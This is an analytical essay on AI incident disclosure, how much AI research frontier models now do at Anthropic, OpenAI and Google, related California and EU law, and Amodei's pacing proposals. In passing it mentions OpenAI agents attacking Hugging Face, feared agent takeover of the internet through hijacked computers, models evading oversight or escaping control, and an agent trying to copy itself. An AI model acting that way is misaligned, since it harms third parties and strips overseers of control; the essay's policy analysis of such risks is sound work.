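METR's reviewers acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing the report. They stand by their conclusions, but their worry had already made one report on an incident somewhat gentler than it might have been.

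The argument works less well as a defence of OpenAI's whole record. The company spoke after Hugging Face in one case and after Reuters in another, and it took until September 10 to tell Australia about something it knew in August. The lawsuit is also mainly about how OpenAI ran its tests. If publishing a report protected against claims like that, a company could carelessly harm outsiders and escape the consequences by describing what had happened.

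A mandatory reporting rule would deal with much of the problem. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that stays silent about an accident avoids the lawsuits and bad press faced by one that reports the same accident. If the law requires a report and punishes concealment more heavily than the accident itself, silence becomes the riskier choice. LawAI argues that such rules also narrow the gap between what companies and governments know about the technology. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that expanding the existing laws would be more durable than the voluntary reporting framework OpenAI has promised.

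Requiring companies to report the incidents they discover gives them a reason not to look for any. OpenAI found some of the 2026 incidents only when it searched old records with better monitoring tools, and a developer that feared the results could decide not to search. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory would help, provided developers also had to report what they found. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

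## What developers disclose about AI systems doing AI research

How soon a more capable AI model will arrive depends partly on how much AI research the models now do themselves. Incident reports don't help officials judge the timing, because they describe what an AI agent has already done. Only the developers have the records that could show how much of the research their models do. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures from these records in 2026, and in November METR reported on what its staff had seen during eleven weeks at Anthropic.

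### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes, which its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* put at more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines merged into its production codebase that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand either. Executives had given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. When Amodei made a similar claim in late 2025, Redwood Research questioned it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*.

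Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions by September 2026, according to Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, which Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic also reported in the filing that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. For the previous quarter, it had reported an eightfold increase and warned that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The two figures may count code differently. If they don't, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and it is hard to believe that useful work grew that much.

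In September Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its research work from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

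The word "leads" could mislead a casual reader, since a person still decides what Claude should work on. The 26 percent figure also depends on how Anthropic divides its research into tasks and weights them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. It would like other developers to reproduce the index with outside validation, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

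The June article also describes tests that more closely resemble research. In one, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

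Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic reported this second result in a footnote, though it is probably the better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher.

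### OpenAI's research intern and Google's code

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based its judgment on its own measurements. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed such tasks one time in three could arguably qualify.

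OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that these figures measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure.

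OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company noted that its computing power had grown greatly since then.

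Google has disclosed less. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30% of the code its engineers submitted involved accepting AI suggestions. That figure covers all of Google, including products such as Search and Android that have little to do with building Gemini. The Future of Life Institute criticised xAI in July for publishing no data on whether its models can do AI research.

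| Developer | What it counts | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Production code that it attributes to Claude | More than 80% (May 2026) | Time people spend directing and reviewing |
| Anthropic | Research work that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Who chose the work, and how much it mattered |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays (August 2026) | Whether anyone used the results |
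| Google | Submitted code involving accepted AI suggestions | Well over 30% (April 2025) | How much of that code AI wrote |

These numbers can't show which company has automated more of its research. Google counts a code change if an engineer accepted one suggestion in it, while Anthropic counts individual lines. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 have different units. The dates also affect the comparison, because Anthropic's index rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months.

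### How 90% of the code can yield a small gain in speed

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Suppose a project takes 100 working days. Researchers spend 30 writing code, 30 choosing experiments, studying results and reviewing code, and 40 waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips. Then AI takes over 90% of the coding, and coding time falls from 30 days to three. The project now takes 73 days instead of 100, so research is about 1.37 times as fast.

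Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 10. Even if the code took no time, the project would still need 70 days and the gain would be only 1.43. If the code were ten times faster but researchers needed seven extra days to review it, the project would take 80 days and the gain would be 1.25.

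Anthropic acknowledged in June that human review of code had become a bottleneck. In an internal study published in October, it found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

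By the same arithmetic, AI could speed up research considerably without doing all of it. If AI also made the experiments run twice as fast, the wait in the example would fall from 40 days to 20, the project would take 53 days, and research would be almost 1.9 times as fast. The tests in which Claude makes training code more efficient therefore matter more for the pace of research than the share of code it writes.

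### How much faster research has become

Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Sceptics could reasonably cite this, since Anthropic was also reporting that Claude wrote most of its code.

METR later read a private version of the report that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible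 as a best guess, but it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which was what readers most needed to know.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

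The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

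METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR stressed that this share is very uncertain and that other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025.

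The estimate depends on the method and the data. METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The latter number may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

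Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR had scores for three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. The estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 excluding the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

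Epoch AI's index fits that argument: in data up to September 1, Epoch found a steady rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more effect on Epoch's, though he could not get a clear explanation of why the indices differ. He considers programming skill more relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development.

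Other evidence suggests that models still struggle with the less routine parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is a small sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reports rising success on the tasks its researchers delegate, but they may choose tasks they expect an agent to manage.

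These findings are compatible with METR's. A model that can't carry a research project to a sound conclusion can still speed up people who can, and Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use Claude as an assistant. The objection that people still do the most important work is therefore a good argument that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived, but a poor one that the pace hasn't doubled. Some well-informed people had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

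### Which figures outsiders have checked

METR's access did not let the public check its work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and its own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

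In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey had too few respondents, its answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the danger of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully, which is the situation METR described six months later.

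Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have remained far higher than other measures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Claude let them produce four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, employees answering informal Slack polls estimated speedups of up to 12 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

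No outsider appears to have verified the 26% index, the shares of AI-written code reported at Anthropic and Google, or OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern. Anthropic faces some legal risk if its figure is wrong, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing for a share sale. But Anthropic presents the acceleration partly as a selling point in that filing, telling investors that its internal use of Claude was "further strengthening our leadership position".

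### What the law lets governments see

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of the risk from using their AI models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

These summaries need only cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A risk counts only if it meets a high threshold for deaths or damage and involves a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Faster research does not count by itself, so Anthropic could double the pace of its research and send California a complete summary that doesn't mention the change. The summaries are confidential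 and transparency reports are due only when a model is released, so developers could have used the three models METR assessed to help build their successors without publishing a document about any of the three.

The EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and it includes AI systems that build or improve other AI systems among the possible causes of losing control. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess risks during development as well as after release, but they only have to give the AI Office a full report on a model when they put it on the market.

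A developer could avoid the disclosures required at release by keeping its best research model in-house. The AI Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that trains a later commercial model might well be essential to a product, so the Commission could argue that the exclusion does not apply. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model reaches the Act's computing threshold, so officials might learn of a model before its release. They would learn from the notice how much computing power the developer had used, but not how much research the model was doing.

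Anthropic's own policy goes further than either law on one point, by requiring its public Risk Reports to cover some internal models. Based on METR's report and the policy's text, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate that the pace has about doubled does not settle the question, because the policy measures the doubling against progress from 2018 to 2024 and METR used a later baseline. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, and no public authority has the power to overrule it.

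### Whether reporting should be mandatory

OpenAI argues that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The main reason for such a rule is that developers now choose whether to publish, which measure to use, and when to release it. The August Risk Report shows how much can depend on that choice, even when a company discloses more than its rivals. If research is speeding up, a figure published six months late will also be out of date.

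Reports could also help officials see whether a safety measure had its intended effect. In August, OpenAI put tighter security restrictions on its Astra model. The computing power going to Astra-class models then fell by 59% in a week in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. An official who knew only about the restrictions might have assumed that OpenAI's research had slowed far more than it did. OpenAI published these figures voluntarily, and no law would have required another developer to do the same.

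Companies object that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining exactly what had sped up its research would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument is serious, because a report that every developer could use to accelerate would worsen the danger it was meant to reveal. The argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish.

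Confidential reports to governments would answer much of this objection. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends them, possibly with only industry-wide totals published. It suggests that governments start by collecting information on how companies divide their computing power, how they split spending between labour and capital, where they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. This information would reveal little about any particular method. But governments can leak or lose data, and voters could not tell from industry-wide totals which company was moving fastest.

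Gaming is harder to prevent. If a law limited the share of research that AI "leads", a company could have employees approve a few intermediate steps and report the same work as AL3 instead of AL4, or it could split one large task into ten small ones. Asking for several measures would make this more difficult, particularly if some came from billing and computing records that the company needs for its business. An auditor could also re-rate a sample of tasks. No single number should trigger a severe penalty while companies can change it this easily.

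The remaining objection is that nobody agrees on what to measure. METR had better access than any regulator and still could not rule out a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so a law that required one official rate of acceleration would probably give false precision. Governments could instead require companies to disclose the data METR used, such as benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use, and let more than one group of experts interpret it. Regular scores for unreleased models would probably be the most useful first step, because they would show whether those models were pulling ahead of released ones, even if nobody could yet say how much of the gain came from AI.

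## The companies' call to slow down and the charge of self-interest

Executives and employees of frontier developers spent much of 2026 arguing that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, while their companies kept training stronger models and raising enormous sums. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed proposals for slowing down in two essays, one published before his company went public and one after. Critics suspected that he wanted to protect Anthropic from competitors or impress its investors.

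### What the companies' leaders and staff proposed

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving at a very different speed from political institutions, which he compared to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The following month, employees of frontier developers published an open letter signed by 1,224 people. They argued that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. thezvi, who supports the request, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for preparation and did not call for a slower pace at the time.

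Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

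He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
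3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them with the extra time. He thought an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could study current models for the faults they need to fix.

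In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he turned from agreements between companies to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers:

- Risk assessments. A developer would assess a frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
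- Tests and audits. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators. These would become compulsory for every frontier developer.
- A speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
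- Pacing. Regulators could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would set the thresholds. Amodei suggested no figures.

He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. This was stricter than his position in 2025, when he accepted that a federal transparency standard could override state laws, and much stricter than what OpenAI and Google requested that year.

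The speed limit is the newest idea, and its effect depends on how often a developer finishes a model. Suppose a new one is ready every 120 days. Without a limit, each model could help build its successor for all 120 days. If it had to wait 90 days first, it could help for only 30, and older models would have to do the work until then. If research sped up and a new model arrived every 60 days, the same wait would prevent any model from helping build its direct successor. The limit would therefore slow development more as self-improvement got faster, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. A developer might get around it by splitting one large advance into several small ones, unless the agency measured progress from a fixed starting point.

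Amodei also announced measures Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic was also testing a 14-day version of the speed limit. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others.

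### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Other chief executives responded to the September essay within two days. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no proposals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* fairly concludes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

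President Trump rejected the call to slow down. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In response, the article cites George Stigler's theory that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them. Trump's question assumes that Amodei's rules would ruin Anthropic, which Amodei obviously doesn't expect. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which leaves little room for the leading country to slow down. He still signed the White House accord, which includes outside auditors, later that month, and his administration set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Amodei praised the hotline in his second essay.

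The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some of this complaint is accurate. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, restrict its remote use of data centres and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request that China accept second place to the United States.

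The New Indian Express analyses the problem with a mathematical model of a two-country race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Each side decides whether to pause based on the gap between them, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and its uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei's plan assumes this would happen and uses export controls to prevent it. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting because it comes to expect a worse catastrophe, not because it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing Beijing detailed evidence about dangerous incidents could do more to bring about an agreement than tighter chip controls, although the controls might still give the United States more time to negotiate.

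Even willing governments would struggle to verify each other's compliance. Amodei cites the US–Soviet agreements that capped missiles, but satellites could count missile launchers, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei's third step has four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and the later stages would probably need inspectors inside both countries' data centres.

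### Whether the rules would entrench the leaders

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that his proposals would massively benefit Anthropic. According to the article, the rules would be so expensive that only large companies could afford them, so new competitors would give up and leave the market to the companies already in it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had earlier accused Anthropic of promoting state rules that hurt start-ups.

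The first claim may well be true. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a programme of outside evaluation. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the main duties in California's SB 53, would have to spend 40% of its revenue to spend as much. But a law could require something simpler, and six people from the nonprofit METR do similar work at Anthropic for far less.

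The second claim is weaker, because Amodei would exempt companies below the frontier. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no new duties. A newcomer would face the rules only once it built models about as capable as Anthropic's, which already takes a great deal of money. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that rules aimed only at the leading companies would let those companies write them and then "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases him. He has a point about who would write the rules, since only the leading companies would have direct experience of them.

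The danger is greater for developers of open models. マイナビニュース describes the principles as covering companies at or near the frontier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so the best of them might be covered. A regulator could then block an open model for inadequate safeguards, and its developer might have no way to fix them, since users can remove safeguards from their own copies. Blocking open models could remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. It could also be the right decision if a model would help people make biological weapons.

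Anthropic could also benefit if everyone slowed down while it was ahead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed limiting it. Amodei says he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader. His explanation about weak models is plausible, but his view changed at a convenient time for his company.

But a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would help the developers behind them. Anthropic's six-week delay is more than a third of the four-month lead that closed models have over open ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. The entrenchment argument is therefore strong against a rule that slows every developer equally and makes entry expensive, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic would delay its own model while Google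 did not.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

Amodei's second step could require competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

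Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose a different way to organise safety talks. Recent price cuts give some support to their suspicion. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, as Yeni Şafak reports. A company in a price war has an obvious reason to want a pause in competition. If three developers agreed not to release a stronger model before March, each could stop worrying that a rival would take its customers, and customers would wait longer for better products. The agreement might also give each company's safety team three more months.

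A waiver limited to safety warnings and common tests would be less useful to companies that wanted to stop competing, particularly if government lawyers attended the meetings and published the agreements. An agreement on pace is harder to police because its purpose is to slow development.

Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because every developer would have to obey a waiting period set by Congress and none would need to consult a competitor. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although an earlier plan from the group put an international agreement first. Amodei's November principles depend much less on agreements between companies than his September essay did, so the cartel charge applies mainly to the essay.

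### The stock listings

Anthropic made its plans for a share sale public on October 26 and listed on the Nasdaq in November. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, and Altman called going public this year "ill-advised". xAI is part of SpaceX, which listed in June.

Some readers saw the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale, arguing that a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its filing when Amodei published the essay. But the argument holds only if the warnings raised the company's value and were made for that purpose.

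There is little evidence that the warnings raised Anthropic's valuation. Yeni Şafak reported that the expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, and it gave slowing growth and falling prices as the main worries. Those problems may have hidden a benefit from the warnings, but nobody has shown one. CNBC reported that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the second essay, after an unsteady first week of trading, but one day's movement proves very little. That essay also came after the share sale, so it can't have been meant to raise the offer price, though Anthropic's founders still benefit when the shares go up.

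The second essay effectively advertised Claude. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had made this faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, according to Mynavi News. Investors appear to have reacted to his claim about what Claude could do, which he made while describing a safety measure.

The filing has about 94 pages of risk factors. Anthropic warned that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. It also disclosed that its positions on regulation could bring "political backlash", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. These passages are weak evidence of sincerity, because US law requires companies to disclose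 material risks and their lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, Yeni Şafak reports. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a long delay in releasing new ones would badly hurt sales. The company had also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It will have to pay many of its suppliers even if it doesn't need all the capacity. These commitments give Anthropic a much clearer financial reason to keep releasing models than to exaggerate their dangers.

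Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to abandon its restraint, so its leaders couldn't blame the stock market if it did. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of the board.

### How much the calls commit anyone to

A sceptic can set aside the companies' motives and ask what they have bound themselves to do. The table compares what each proposal asked of others with what its authors committed to do themselves.

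| Date (2026) | Proposal | What it asked of others | What its authors undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Government support for tools to pace AI development | Nothing |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Embedded evaluators everywhere, then coordination between companies and countries | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| September | Altman's reply | Agreement that pacing is needed | Evaluators with employee-level access at OpenAI |
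| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | A federal law based on five principles | A six-week delay, a 14-day wait and staff moves |

Anthropic can reverse any of its promises in the right-hand column. Amodei presented the November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had really planned to start training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

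Anthropic also released its Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models in November. Freedom Bunker reports that it then paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The pause will cost Anthropic less in its first weeks than it would have a month earlier, because customers have just received new models.

OpenAI did less than Altman had promised. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data where an assessment needs them. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of employee-level access, and notes that OpenAI said the programme fulfilled the White House accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees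 tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That right is meaningful, but an employee who wants to contradict her managers might still go unheard.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf argues that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. He also remarks that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the share sale.

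Amodei has since accepted much of the first point. He now writes that self-regulation is not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. A developer that asks for a law it would have to obey is offering more than a voluntary promise. But Congress has not passed such a law, and Anthropic loses nothing by supporting a bill that fails. Its conduct when a specific bill is close to passing would be better evidence, since companies have often supported regulation in general and fought over the details.

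### Present harms and company conduct

Other critics complain that talk of self-improving AI distracts people from what the companies are doing now. They assume officials have limited time, so a hearing about a future catastrophe replaces one about copyright, jobs or electricity bills. The companies would gain from this, because rules on present harms cost them money immediately, while rules on superintelligence might never apply.

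Public debate in 2026 did not fit that assumption well. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August politicians were talking mostly about data centres and the Hugging Face attack was not yet a huge story. By September, popular anger at the industry had combined with fear of uncontrolled agents. She thinks many people on the left had previously dismissed AI risk as something the companies invented to sell their products. Concern about one danger seems to have made people more willing to hear about the other, at least for a while.

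Some measures would also help with both. A duty to report incidents would apply whether an agent had leaked a customer's medical records or tried to copy itself. Amodei wants to keep existing civil liability, so that a company that complied with an AI safety law could still be sued for carelessness.

Sacks's alternative to new safety rules was product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. This suits common, moderately expensive harms, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to prevent them. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and Anthropic has told investors that it might be unable to insure against such an event. Victims who won in court could still receive only a fraction of what they lost.

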